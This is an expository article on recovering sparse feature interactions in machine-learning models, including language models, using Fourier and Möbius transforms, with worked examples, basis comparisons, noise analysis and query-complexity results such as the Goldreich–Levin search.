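# Recovering sparse interactions in machine-learning models with Fourier and Möbius transforms

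## What is an interaction, and why can they not all be measured one by one?

A feature interaction is a joint effect that several parts of a model's input, or several of its internal components, have on its output beyond the sum of their separate effects. Researchers look for interactions by masking, which means hiding some of the parts, running the model again and recording how the output changes. With n parts there are 2^n ways to choose which to hide and equally many possible interactions, far too many to test one by one when n is large. A line of work that borrows from signal processing and coding theory assumes that only a few interactions matter and tries to recover them from a modest number of runs. It describes the model's behaviour under masking with either the Fourier transform or the Möbius transform. The methods from this line that target language models, SPEX and ProxySPEX, both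 come from the University of California, Berkeley.

### Masking and the value function

In this literature, a feature is any unit the researcher chooses to keep or mask. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) treats pieces of a prompt, training examples and components inside the model as features, and each kind is masked differently. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) mask a word by replacing it with the placeholder token for an unknown word, and they mask part of a photograph by dividing it into a 6 × 8 grid and blurring the chosen cells. Masking a training example means retraining the model without it. To mask components inside a model, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits the model's internal activations into many separate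 directions. They subtract the chosen directions from the activation and run the remaining layers on what is left.

The value function f(S) reduces the model's output to a single number when only the features in the set S are kept. For a classifier, this number is usually the logit, the raw score of a class before the model converts scores into probabilities. Generated text has no such score, so Kang and colleagues measure how probable the model's answer to the full prompt remains when parts of the prompt are removed. They use the negative log-perplexity, which is the average log-probability per token of that original answer. A higher value means that the masking has disturbed the answer less. For a true-or-false question put to GPT-4o mini, they used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". One evaluation of f is called a query, and it usually requires one run of the model.

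Any interaction found this way is a property of f, and f depends on the choice of mask. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each direction's contribution, there was less interaction, and a model built from single-feature effects ranked the combinations better in eight of nine settings.

### Where one score per feature fails

The standard example is a sentence from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a version of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of reviews. The sentence scored +0.98, but −0.96 when "never" was masked.

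The words "never" and "fails" each lower the sentiment on their own, but together they raise it strongly. Kang and colleagues report in *SPEX* that LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that assign one number to each word, give both words a positive score. That is defensible, since deleting either word breaks the double negative. But a reader of those scores would conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise, and could not tell that the positive sentiment comes from the two words together.

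A made-up function shows the same failure in exact numbers. Take four features and let

f(x) = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3,

where each x is 1 if the feature is kept and 0 if it is masked. Feature 1 contributes 2 by itself, features 2 and 3 contribute 3 but only together, and feature 4 does nothing.

| Masked | Kept set S | x1 x2 x3 x4 | f | Change from the full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | {1,2,3,4} | 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 0 |
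| 1 | {2,3,4} | 0 1 1 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | {1,3,4} | 1 0 1 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | {1,2,4} | 1 1 0 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 | {1,2,3} | 1 1 1 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | {1,4} | 1 0 0 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 1 and 4 | {2,3} | 0 1 1 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | {2} | 0 1 0 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | {3} | 0 0 1 0 | 0 | −5 |
| all | none | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | −5 |

The other six values repeat ones in the table, because feature 4 changes nothing.

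Masking feature 2 lowers the output by 3, masking feature 3 lowers it by 3, and masking both also lowers it by 3. The four losses from masking one feature at a time add up to 8, although the whole output is only 5. No pair of scores for features 2 and 3 can match all three results, because the single maskings require each score to be 3 and the joint masking requires them to sum to 3. The Shapley value gives each feature 1.5, which matches the joint masking but neither of the single ones.

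How often interactions matter in practice varies. Ma and colleagues took the 16 strongest sparse-autoencoder features for each prompt and measured the output for 384 of their 65,536 combinations. For subject–verb agreement in the Mistral-7B model, single-feature effects left a median of about 2% of the variance unexplained. Across 18 pairings of model and behaviour, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.978 with single features and 0.996 with pairs added. On a harder test, steering a model on the MMLU-Pro question set, adding pairs raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. One score per feature is therefore sometimes nearly enough, but finding out when requires testing the predictions on unseen combinations of features.

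### A definition

Two features i and j interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. With some background set S of other features kept, the difference is

f(S ∪ {i,j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S).

For features 2 and 3 with nothing else kept, this is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3. With features 1 and 4 in the background, it is 5 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 3 again. For features 1 and 2 with nothing else kept, it is 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a set T of any size by evaluating f on the background plus each subset of T and summing the values with signs that alternate with the subset's size. The number of features in T is the order of the interaction, and one measurement at order k takes 2^k queries.

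In the made-up function, the background does not affect the pair's interaction. In a real model it generally does, since two words may reinforce each other in one context and not in another, so a definition of interaction must specify which backgrounds to use. The Möbius transform uses the empty background, with everything outside T masked. The Fourier transform averages over all backgrounds, up to a constant factor.

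### The two expansions

The Möbius expansion writes f as a sum of AND patterns. The pattern for a set T is 1 when the mask keeps every feature in T and 0 otherwise, and the Möbius coefficient I(T) is its weight. Economists know it as the Harsanyi dividend. The expansion and the formula for its coefficients are

f(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all T ⊆ S,

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) f(S), summed over all S ⊆ T.

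A query therefore returns the sum of all the Möbius coefficients that lie inside the kept set.

The Fourier expansion, also called the Walsh–Hadamard transform, uses parity patterns instead. The pattern for T is +1 when the mask keeps an even number of the features in T and −1 when it keeps an odd number. With F(T) for the weights,

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all T,

F(T) = 2^−n Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S), summed over all S.

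Here every query involves all 2^n coefficients, each with a plus or a minus sign. Both expansions are exact, and either one reproduces all 16 values of the made-up function:

| Set T | Möbius I(T) | Fourier F(T) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 1.75 |
| {1} | 2 | −1 |
| {2} | 0 | −0.75 |
| {3} | 0 | −0.75 |
| {2,3} | 3 | 0.75 |
| the other eleven sets | 0 | 0 |

The Möbius column lists the coefficients of the formula. In the Fourier column, 1.75 is the average of f over all masks. A helpful feature gets a negative coefficient because the parity pattern for a single feature equals −1 when the mask keeps that feature. For example, feature 2 adds 3 to f when feature 3 is present and nothing when it is absent. Its average effect is therefore 1.5, and F({2}) is minus half of that, or −0.75.

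The function has two nonzero coefficients in one expansion and five in the other, so whether a function is sparse depends on the basis. The gap widens with interaction order, because a single AND of d features has 2^d nonzero Fourier coefficients (Erginbas, Kang et al., 2026, *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*).

Throughout, S is the set of kept features and a 1 in x means kept. Conventions differ between papers and sometimes within one. The text of *SPEX* first defines S as the masked words and a few lines later uses 1 for a kept word. Using the wrong convention can reverse a word's apparent effect. An illustration in Kang and colleagues' paper prints seven Fourier terms for the review sentence, among them −0.45 for "never", +0.70 for "never" with "fails" and +0.97 for those two with "impress". If 1 means masked, the seven terms sum to +0.44 for the full sentence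 and −0.94 without "never", so the score correctly falls when "never" is deleted. If 1 means kept, the sums are −0.10 and +0.60, and deleting "never" appears to improve the review.

Swapping the convention reverses the sign of every odd-order Fourier coefficient and leaves the rest unchanged. The swap can change how many Möbius coefficients are nonzero. With y = 1 for masked, the made-up function becomes 5 − 2·y1 − 3·y2 − 3·y3 + 3·y2·y3, which has five terms instead of two.

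### Counting the candidates

A prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and 166,167,000 triples. It has 2^1000 sets of words in all, a number with 302 digits. Measuring every pair with all other words masked would take 500,501 queries: one with everything masked, 1,000 with a single word kept and 499,500 with two. At one second per query, that is nearly six days for a single prompt, and adding the triples would bring the total to more than five years. The measurements would also be poor, because each would come from a prompt with all but two or three words hidden. Kang and colleagues report in *SPEX* that earlier methods that score interactions by listing them reached only about 20 features.

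For an arbitrary function f, no method can guarantee finding every interaction without evaluating f on every mask. If f is nonzero for only one mask, for example, evaluating it on all the others returns only zeros, which is also what a function with no interactions could return.

Researchers instead aim for a subquadratic number of queries, one that grows more slowly than n². They want to use fewer queries than there are pairs, even though the interactions they find may involve three, four or five features. In *ProxySPEX*, for instance, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested inputs of up to 512 words with at most 8·n·log2(n) masks. For 512 words, that is 36,864 masks, compared with 130,816 pairs.

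Whether a method needs fewer queries than there are pairs depends on how many interactions there are to find. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, on the order of K·n queries suffice to recover K nonzero Möbius coefficients among n features. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 queries for 100 interactions among 1,000 features, and 500,000 for 500 interactions, which is about as many as there are pairs. If no interaction involves more than t features, the bound drops to the order of K·t·log n, or roughly 5,000 queries for the same 100 interactions with t = 5.

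### Two assumptions

Recovering the interactions therefore depends on two assumptions about f. The first is sparsity, which means that only s coefficients differ noticeably from zero, with s far below 2^n. The second is low order, which means that the large coefficients belong to small sets of features. Neither assumption follows from how language models work, and a given model may violate either one on a given prompt. Kang and colleagues acknowledge in *SPEX* that their method can fail when f has no sparse structure.

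The theorems assume more than this. The proofs in *Learning to Understand* assume that the nonzero coefficients are at positions drawn uniformly at random and that all the others are exactly zero. Real interactions cluster (the words of one phrase tend to interact with one another), and the small coefficients are not exactly zero. Kang and colleagues argue that clustering should make the search easier, because finding one coefficient gives a hint about where others are. That is plausible, but the proofs do not cover clustered coefficients.

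### Masks, queries, decoding

Methods in this family differ a great deal in detail and share one outline.

1. Choose the masks. SPEX derives them from an error-correcting code, ProxySPEX draws them at random, and the algorithms of Erginbas and colleagues choose later masks in the light of earlier results. Fixing all the masks in advance has the practical merit that the model can run on them in parallel.
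2. Query the model once for each mask and record f. For a large model nearly all the expense is here.
3. Decode: work out which few coefficients, with which values, would produce the recorded numbers.

Decoding can succeed with few queries because each query gives information about many coefficients. In the made-up function, the full input gives 5, the sum of all 16 Möbius coefficients. Masking feature 4 leaves the value at 5, so the eight coefficients whose sets contain feature 4 sum to zero. Nonzero coefficients could also sum to zero, as +3 and −3 do, but Erginbas and colleagues assume that no group of them does. Under that assumption all eight coefficients are zero, and a single extra query has ruled out half the candidates. Masking feature 1 gives 3, so the coefficients whose sets contain feature 1 sum to 2.

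Decoding produces a surrogate, a short formula that approximates the model's output on masked inputs. The surrogate can be tested by querying f on new masks that were not used to fit it. *SPEX* uses 10,000 random test masks per input and reports faithfulness, or R², the share of the variance in the model's output that the surrogate predicts. A value of 1 is perfect, and a value below 0 is worse than always predicting the mean. These masks hide about half of the features, so a high R² is good evidence that the surrogate is accurate on heavily masked inputs, but weaker evidence that it is accurate when few features are masked, which is usually where the explanation is wanted.

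## Which interactions are sparse in the Fourier basis, and which in the Möbius basis?

The made-up function f(x) = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 needs two terms in the Möbius expansion and five in the Fourier expansion, and a short substitution shows where the extra three come from. Write χi for the parity pattern of a single feature, which is +1 when the mask hides feature i and −1 when it keeps it. Then χi = 1 − 2·xi, or xi = (1 − χi)/2, and the parity pattern of a larger set is the product of its members' patterns. Putting this into the function gives

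f = (1 − χ1) + 0.75·(1 − χ2)·(1 − χ3)

f = 1.75 − χ1 − 0.75·χ2 − 0.75·χ3 + 0.75·χ2·χ3.

The single-feature term turns into two parities and the pair into four, and the two constants merge into 1.75.

### AND, parity and OR

The same substitution turns an AND of d features into a product of d factors (1 − χi)/2. Multiplying this out gives one parity for every subset of the d features, each with a coefficient of size 2^−d. An AND of five features is a single Möbius term but 32 Fourier terms of size 1/32. The AND is 1 for only one of the 32 ways to mask those features and 0 for the other 31. Parities are never zero, so the 32 Fourier terms have to cancel on those 31 maskings.

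A parity of d features behaves in the opposite way. It is a product of d factors (1 − 2·xi), which expands into one AND for every subset T of the features, with coefficient (−2)^|T|. A parity of five features has 32 Möbius terms, and the largest coefficient in magnitude is −32, although the function only takes the values +1 and −1.

An OR of d features, which is 1 when the mask keeps at least one of them, is not sparse in either basis. It equals 1 minus the product of the d factors (1 − xi), so its Möbius coefficients are +1 or −1 on each of the 2^d − 1 nonempty subsets of those features. Its Fourier coefficients are 1 − 2^−d on the empty set and −2^−d on every other subset. It would be a single term in a basis of OR functions.

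| Pattern on five features | Terms in the Möbius (AND) basis | Terms in the Fourier (parity) basis | Terms in an OR basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 32, all of size 1/32 | 31, all of size 1 |
| OR | 31, all of size 1 | 32, one of 31/32 and the rest 1/32 | 1 |
| Parity | 32, of sizes 1 to 32 | 1 | 32, of sizes 1 to 32 |

ANDs describe synergy, where several inputs are useless until all are present. They arise whenever a model multiplies features and masking sets a feature to zero. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang, 2023) works this out for a polynomial with the terms β1·x1, β2·x2, β3·x1², β4·x2² and β5·x1·x2. The Möbius coefficient of the pair is exactly β5·x1·x2, and each squared term is part of its own feature's coefficient.

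OR interactions describe redundancy. If two documents in a prompt both contain the answer, masking either one alone changes the model's output little, but masking both changes it a lot. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) illustrates this with an image in which either of two spotty regions is enough to trigger a speckle pattern in the network.

Parities describe sign flips, such as negation. Suppose a sentiment score is +1, and each of two negating words reverses it. The score is the parity χ2·χ3, which is a single Fourier term but takes four terms when written with ANDs, 1 − 2·x2 − 2·x3 + 4·x2·x3. Each word has a negative coefficient and the pair has a large positive one, like "never" and "fails" in the film review. More generally, multiplying a function by χi moves each Fourier coefficient from a set T to T with i added (or removed, if it was already there),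 so the number of terms stays the same.

### The film review in both bases

Real sentences mix these patterns. *SPEX* (Kang et al.) lists seven Fourier terms for "Her acting never fails to impress", which make a good test because they are few enough to convert by hand. The table uses 1 for a kept word, so the odd-order Fourier terms have the opposite signs from those in the paper.

| Words | Fourier coefficient | Möbius coefficient |
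|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.10 |
| never | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| fails | 0.61 | −0.68 |
| to | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| impress | −0.37 | 3.74 |
| never, fails | 0.70 | −1.08 |
| never, impress | −0.53 | −6.00 |
| fails, impress | 0 | −3.88 |
| never, fails, impress | −0.97 | 7.76 |

The two expansions are similar in length, at nine and seven terms, but their coefficients differ much more in size. No Fourier coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value, whereas the Möbius column reaches the full sentence's score of +0.44 by adding 7.76 and 3.74 and then subtracting nearly 12. A 10% error in the 7.76 term would be larger than the score.

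The Möbius column only rewrites the surrogate, so it does not measure the classifier. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues computed Möbius coefficients directly from the masked sentences and found a negative coefficient for "never" by itself, whereas the surrogate gives it +0.70. The two papers may have used different classifiers, and the surrogate was fitted to half-masked sentences, not to single words.

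### Low order keeps the two bases close

Converting a parity term to AND terms, or an AND term to parity terms, produces only terms on subsets of the original term's variables. A function therefore has the same degree in both bases. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) states this as a lemma, that AND patterns up to order k and parity patterns up to order k span the same functions. A function of degree d with s terms in one basis has at most 2^d·s terms in the other, which is four times as many for pairwise interactions and 32 times as many for fifth-order interactions.

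So the choice of basis has little effect on sparsity if interactions are of low order. Butler and colleagues use this in *ProxySPEX*. They fit the surrogate in parities, then rewrite it in ANDs so that an integer-programming solver can find the mask that maximises it.

A single AND of 20 features is one term in the Möbius basis but over a million in the Fourier basis, each about one millionth in size. No method that searches for large Fourier coefficients would detect it.

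### Orthogonality

Two patterns are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over all masks. The parity patterns for any two different sets A and B are orthogonal. Their product is the parity pattern for the features in exactly one of the two sets, and any nonempty parity is +1 on half the masks and −1 on the other half.

ANDs are not orthogonal. The product of the ANDs over feature sets A and B is the AND over A∪B, which is 1 on a fraction 2^−|A∪B| of the masks and 0 on the rest, so its average is positive. Scaled so that identical ANDs have an overlap of 1, the overlap between two ANDs is 2^(−m/2), where m is the number of features in exactly one of the sets. For {2} and {2,3}, the overlap is about 0.71.

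Because the Fourier basis is orthogonal, the variance of f over random masks is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the one on the empty set, which makes the coefficients easy to rank. For the made-up function the variance is 1 + 3·0.5625 = 2.6875. Dropping the pair term lowers it by 0.5625, leaving a surrogate with a faithfulness of 0.79. Dropping the pair term from the Möbius expansion leaves 2·x1, whose faithfulness is 0.16. Both surrogates are first-order, but the Fourier one is the best additive fit, −0.75 + 2·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5·x3 in 0/1 form, whereas the Möbius one is accurate on inputs where almost everything is masked and poor elsewhere.

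Overlap also undermines the standard theory of compressed sensing, which recovers a sparse list of coefficients from a small number of random measurements. Its guarantees require any small group of patterns to be nearly orthogonal on those measurements (the restricted isometry property). Erginbas and colleagues show in an appendix why random masks cannot satisfy this condition for ANDs. Take a set A of d − 1 features and a set B that adds one more, and let the mask keep each feature with probability p. The expected overlap of the two patterns is √p. The guarantees typically require an overlap of at most about 0.4, so p can be at most about 0.16.

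But telling A from B requires a mask that keeps all d − 1 features in A and hides the extra feature in B. A random mask does this with probability p^(d−1)·(1 − p). At p = 0.16, it takes on average about 47 random masks to get one such mask when d = 3, about 1,800 when d = 5, and about 440,000 when d = 8. Raising p makes these masks more common but brings back the overlap.

The calculation by Erginbas and colleagues supports the claim that independent random masks fail when nested sets must be distinguished at high order, but not their broader conclusion that the AND basis requires adaptive designs such as their own. The algorithm in *Learning to Understand* uses masks fixed in advance. Its theorems hold because those masks are carefully structured and the nonzero coefficients are assumed to be at random positions.

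### Noise

Suppose each model output has an independent error with variance σ². A Möbius coefficient of order k is a signed sum of 2^k outputs, so its error has variance 2^k·σ². With σ = 0.1, the typical error is 0.57 at order five and 3.2 at order ten. A Fourier coefficient is a signed average of outputs over masks, so its error variance is σ²/2^n when it is computed from all 2^n outputs. When it is estimated from m random masks, the error variance is σ²/m plus another term proportional to 1/m, which appears because the other coefficients no longer cancel exactly.

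This comparison slightly favors the Fourier basis because it uses more queries for the Fourier coefficient. In the made-up function with σ = 0.5, the four outputs used to compute I({2,3}) = 3 give an error of 1.0, so the signal is three times the noise. The sixteen outputs used to compute F({2,3}) = 0.75 give an error of 0.125, so the signal is six times the noise. But with sixteen queries, each of the four Möbius outputs could be measured four times, which would halve the error and raise that ratio to six as well. With equal numbers of queries, the two ratios always match for a function's highest-order terms, because the Möbius coefficient of such a term with k features is its Fourier coefficient multiplied by (−2)^k. The advantage of the Fourier basis is that the same sixteen outputs give all sixteen coefficients at that precision, while the repeated queries for {2,3} provide no information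 about feature 1.

Repeating queries also doesn't help when the model is deterministic, as a classifier's logit usually is. The direct formula for I(T) then has no error, and the noise that the algorithms handle is the many small coefficients they assume to be zero. The Möbius basis magnifies these too. A term of ±0.01 that follows the parity of ten features barely changes the output, and it is a single coefficient of 0.01 in the Fourier basis. In the Möbius basis, it produces a coefficient of 10.24 on the full set of ten and 1,023 smaller ones on its proper subsets.

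Kang and colleagues switched from the Möbius basis to the Fourier basis in *SPEX* because, they write, the earlier Möbius algorithm in practice "fails due to noise being amplified by the non-orthogonality of the Möbius basis". The earlier paper proved that a version of the algorithm tolerates noise, but the proof adds noise of equal variance to every subsampled coefficient, not to the model's outputs. If noise of variance σ² is added to each output, a subsample of 128 masks gives coefficients whose noise variance ranges from σ² to 128σ². The proof therefore leaves out the amplification that later made the algorithm fail.

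The earlier paper also reports successes on real models. The tests covered three tasks with about 20 features each. On two of them, the paper's representations were clearly more faithful than Shapley or Banzhaf values with the same number of terms, though a LASSO step had refined them. The failure presumably appears on longer inputs.

Geneticists have argued over the same point when describing how a protein's function depends on its mutations. They can measure interactions either from one reference sequence, the wild type, or as averages over all sequences. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) simulated noisy measurements and found that reference-based terms had far larger errors than a single measurement, and that these errors grew steeply with the order of the interaction. Averaged terms were more precise than a single measurement.

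Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, replied that the problem came from computing each term by direct subtraction, which few people do. They simulated 12 sites with interactions up to order three and fitted both kinds of model by least squares. The two fits were identical at every noise level, because both models span the same functions. Direct subtraction did much worse.

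The predictions agree, but a truncated least-squares fit does not return the true reference-based terms. For example, the additive fit to the made-up function gives feature 2 a weight of 1.5, but the function's Möbius coefficient I({2}) is 0.

Dupic and colleagues add that the equivalence no longer holds once the fit includes a penalty such as LASSO. This matters for sparse recovery, which relies on favoring functions with few nonzero coefficients. The absolute coefficients of a five-feature parity sum to 1 when it is written as a parity and to 243 when it is written as ANDs, so fits that penalize this sum will generally choose different functions in the two bases.

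### What each basis measures against

The Möbius coefficient of a set T measures the interaction among its features when all other features are blank. The Fourier coefficient is the average of that interaction over all settings of the other features, multiplied by (−1/2)^|T|. For {2,3} in the made-up function, the average interaction is 3 and the factor is 1/4, which gives the 0.75 found above.

In *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016) liken interactions measured from a single reference to a Taylor expansion, which is accurate around one point. They liken interactions averaged over all backgrounds to a Fourier expansion, which describes the whole landscape, and consider the averaged version possibly the most informative for biological systems.

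In the film review, the choice of basis changes the sign of the interaction between "never" and "fails". In the seven-term surrogate, the interaction is −1.08 when every other word is masked and +2.80 when averaged over backgrounds. In the intact sentence, where "impress" is present, it is +6.68. This last value is the relevant one for explaining why the model rated the review positively, but neither basis has a single coefficient equal to it.

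Using the intact input as a third reference point solves this. The function is expanded in ANDs of the variables yi = 1 − xi, where 1 means masked. The coefficient of a pair is the effect of deleting both words from the full sentence, minus the effects of deleting each one alone. An OR of kept features has only two terms in this basis, because it equals 1 minus an AND of masked ones. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states exchanged. Choosing between an AND basis and an OR basis therefore means choosing the blank input or the intact one as the reference.

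The drawback is that ANDs of kept features expand into many terms, which is why the made-up function went from two terms to five when 1 stood for masked. Park and colleagues raise the same problem with the choice of wild type, since choosing a different sequence can make the same protein look simple or complex.

The purpose of the analysis can also determine which basis to use. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) studies whether a prediction stays the same when features are added to an explanation. It uses the AND basis because parities treat adding and removing a feature symmetrically.

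### Other bases

*Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) treats these bases as one family, each derived from a different way of shifting a set. Removing elements gives the Möbius basis up to signs, adding elements gives the basis defined relative to the intact input, and toggling elements gives parities. The paper focuses mainly on the basis from adding elements because it suits goods that substitute for one another.

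In the paper's running example, a tablet and a laptop are worth 2 each and also 2 together, while a tablet and its pen are worth more together than apart. The example has only pairwise interactions, so the value function needs a similar number of terms in each basis, with five in the paper's own basis, five in the Möbius basis and six in the Fourier basis.

Their measurements show a larger gap. One set of functions scores the placement of sensors in a water network, where the score for each possible contamination event depends only on the most useful sensor chosen, like a graded OR. With 20 candidate sensors, the function had exactly 102 terms in their basis. In the Fourier basis it was dense, and keeping half a million of the roughly one million coefficients still left a small error. But 512 Fourier coefficients were enough to bring the relative error down to 0.014%. An explanation needs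 only a short, very good approximation, which a strictly dense function can still have.

The new basis had a smaller advantage for simulated bidders in an auction of 98 goods. For local and regional bidders, it needed about half as many coefficients as the Fourier basis (813 against 1,779 for regional bidders). No method recovered the function exactly for national bidders. Wendler and colleagues also point out that these bases are not orthogonal, so they lack the restricted isometry property and the robustness guarantees that come with it.

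A model may well use ANDs for some features and ORs for others, and then no single reference point gives a short list of terms. For example, the sum of an AND of five features and an OR of five different ones has 32 Möbius terms and 63 Fourier terms, but only two terms if both ANDs and ORs are allowed. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) proposes such a mixed description. Its method splits each masked output into a part described by AND terms and a part described by OR terms, and looks for the split that leaves the fewest large terms.

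A description that mixes Fourier and Möbius terms is not unique. With n features there are 2^n outputs and nearly twice as many possible coefficients, so infinitely many mixed descriptions reproduce the model exactly. The strength that a mixed method assigns to a pair of words therefore depends on how it splits the model between the two bases, as well as on the model itself.

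## How many queries are enough in principle?

The number of queries needed depends on whether the learner can choose the masks. Learning theorists have studied the problem since the late 1980s, mostly in the Fourier basis, and distinguish two settings. In the random-example model, the learner receives random masks with their outputs, and each mask keeps each feature independently with probability 1/2. In the query model, the learner picks the masks. Bshouty and Feldman (2002), in *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries*, point out that learners often have no query access. A hospital, for instance, cannot choose which combination of symptoms a patient has. Masking is an exception because a researcher can run the model on any mask.

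Computing the coefficients from the recorded outputs also takes time. Several of the methods below need few queries but still take about n^d computing steps when interactions go up to order d.

### Noisy parity

Suppose f is the parity of an unknown subset T of 1,000 features, and each output independently has the wrong sign with probability 10%. The task is to find T.

Without errors, random masks would be enough. Each output gives one linear equation modulo 2 in the 1,000 unknowns "is feature i in T?", and slightly more than 1,000 equations can be solved by elimination. Errors break this method because elimination adds equations together, and a sum of 20 equations that are each right 90% of the time is right only 50.6% of the time.

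Roughly 9,000 random masks are still enough to identify T, because the true parity agrees with about 90% of the outputs and any other parity with about half. But comparing every parity with the outputs means checking 2^1000 of them. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method, and cryptographers build encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists. If T has at most d features, a computer can try every set of up to d features, but for d = 5 this means about eight trillion sets.

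The problem is easy if the algorithm can choose its masks. It can query a random mask and the 1,000 masks that differ from it in one feature. Flipping a feature in T reverses the sign of the output, and flipping any other feature doesn't change it. With 10% errors, each comparison is right 82% of the time. After 57 rounds with new random masks, a majority vote on each feature classifies all 1,000 correctly with probability above 99%. This takes 57,057 queries, several times the number of random examples needed, but almost no computation.

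In Fourier terms, noisy parity is a function with one large coefficient. According to *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, a function with outputs ±1 that agrees with a parity on a fraction 1/2 + ε of the masks has a coefficient of 2ε on that parity, which is 0.8 here.

### Searching by prefix

Flipping one feature at a time no longer works when f mixes many parities of similar size. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm (1989) handles that case. According to *Cubic Goldreich-Levin* (2022), the original motivation was to construct pseudorandom generators in cryptography. *Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum* (Kushilevitz and Mansour, 1993) applied the same search to learning.

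Given a function scaled to have outputs between −1 and 1, the algorithm finds every set T whose Fourier coefficient has absolute value at least θ.

1. Put the features in a fixed order. Split all 2^n sets into those that contain feature 1 and those that do not.
2. Estimate the weight of each group, meaning the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients.
3. Discard every group whose estimated weight is below θ²/2.
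4. Split each remaining group by the next feature and repeat until the last feature.

Squared coefficients cannot cancel when summed, so a group that contains a coefficient of size θ has weight at least θ². Across all groups, the squared coefficients sum to the mean of f², which is at most 1, so only a limited number of groups can be heavy at any stage.

Estimating a weight seems to require the very coefficients that the algorithm is looking for, but two queries at a time are enough. Suppose the search has decided the first ℓ features, and the group consists of all sets whose members among those features are exactly A. Draw one random mask z for the remaining features and two independent random masks y and y′ for the first ℓ. Then average

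f(y,z) · f(y′,z) · χA(y) · χA(y′)

over many draws, where χA is the parity pattern of A. Averaging f(y,z)·χA(y) over y removes every coefficient outside the group and leaves a function of z whose coefficients are those of the group. The mean square of that function is the weight. Using two separate masks y and y′ gives the square without bias.

On the made-up function f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, with a weight threshold of 0.5 and exact weights, the search runs like this.

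| Features decided | Groups kept, with weights | Groups discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | without 1: 4.75; with 1: 1 | none |
| 1 and 2 | neither: 3.625; only 2: 1.125; only 1: 1 | both 1 and 2 |
| 1 to 3 | none: 3.0625; only 1: 1; only 2, only 3, and 2 with 3: 0.5625 each | 1 with 3 |
| 1 to 4 | ∅, {1}, {2}, {3} and {2,3}, with the same weights | the five groups that add feature 4 |

With four features, the search checks 22 groups to find five of the 16 coefficients, so it saves no work. With 1,000 features and five coefficients to find, it would check at most 10 groups per feature, or 10,000 in all, instead of 2^1000 coefficients.

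The same argument bounds the number of queries. If every estimate is within θ²/4 of the truth, the surviving groups each weigh at least θ²/4, so each level has at most 4/θ² of them. An estimate that accurate takes on the order of 1/θ⁴ pairs of queries. The total over n levels is on the order of n/θ⁶, up to a logarithm, and *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) gives the standard bound as O((n/θ⁶)·log(n/(δθ))), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. *Approximating Sumset Size* (2021) states that, with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a list of O(1/θ²) sets that includes every set whose coefficient has size at least θ and none whose coefficient has size below θ/2. Measuring one listed coefficient to within ε then takes on the order of (1/ε²)·log(1/δ) queries (*A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm*, 2025).

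Nothing here limits the order of the interactions. The algorithm finds a parity of 500 features as readily as a single one.

The algorithm can also learn whole classes of functions, such as decision trees with L leaves and outputs ±1. Each leaf is an AND of the conditions on its path, so the absolute values of its Fourier coefficients sum to 1, and those of the whole tree sum to at most L. The squares of the tree's coefficients smaller than ε/L therefore sum to at most ε, so a search with θ = ε/L finds all the coefficients that matter. Blum, Furst and colleagues (1993), in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, used the algorithm to predict ORs of ANDs somewhat better than chance. They describe this as the first positive result for learning such formulas in polynomial time in a nontrivial model.

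The search needs too many queries for large models. With 1,000 features and θ = 0.1, n/θ⁶ is a billion queries before constant factors, and even θ = 0.3 takes 1.4 million. The search must also finish one level before starting the next, so it makes its queries in 1,000 successive rounds. Later algorithms avoid both problems by hashing the coefficients into random bins instead of splitting them by prefix. The original search is still used on smaller functions. For example, *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes it as a form of branch and bound and applies it to the internal representations of neural networks.

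### Estimating every low-order coefficient

The oldest and simplest method for random masks is the low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all masks, so the algorithm can estimate it from a random sample of them. It does this for every set of up to d features, using the same sample each time, and adds up the resulting terms.

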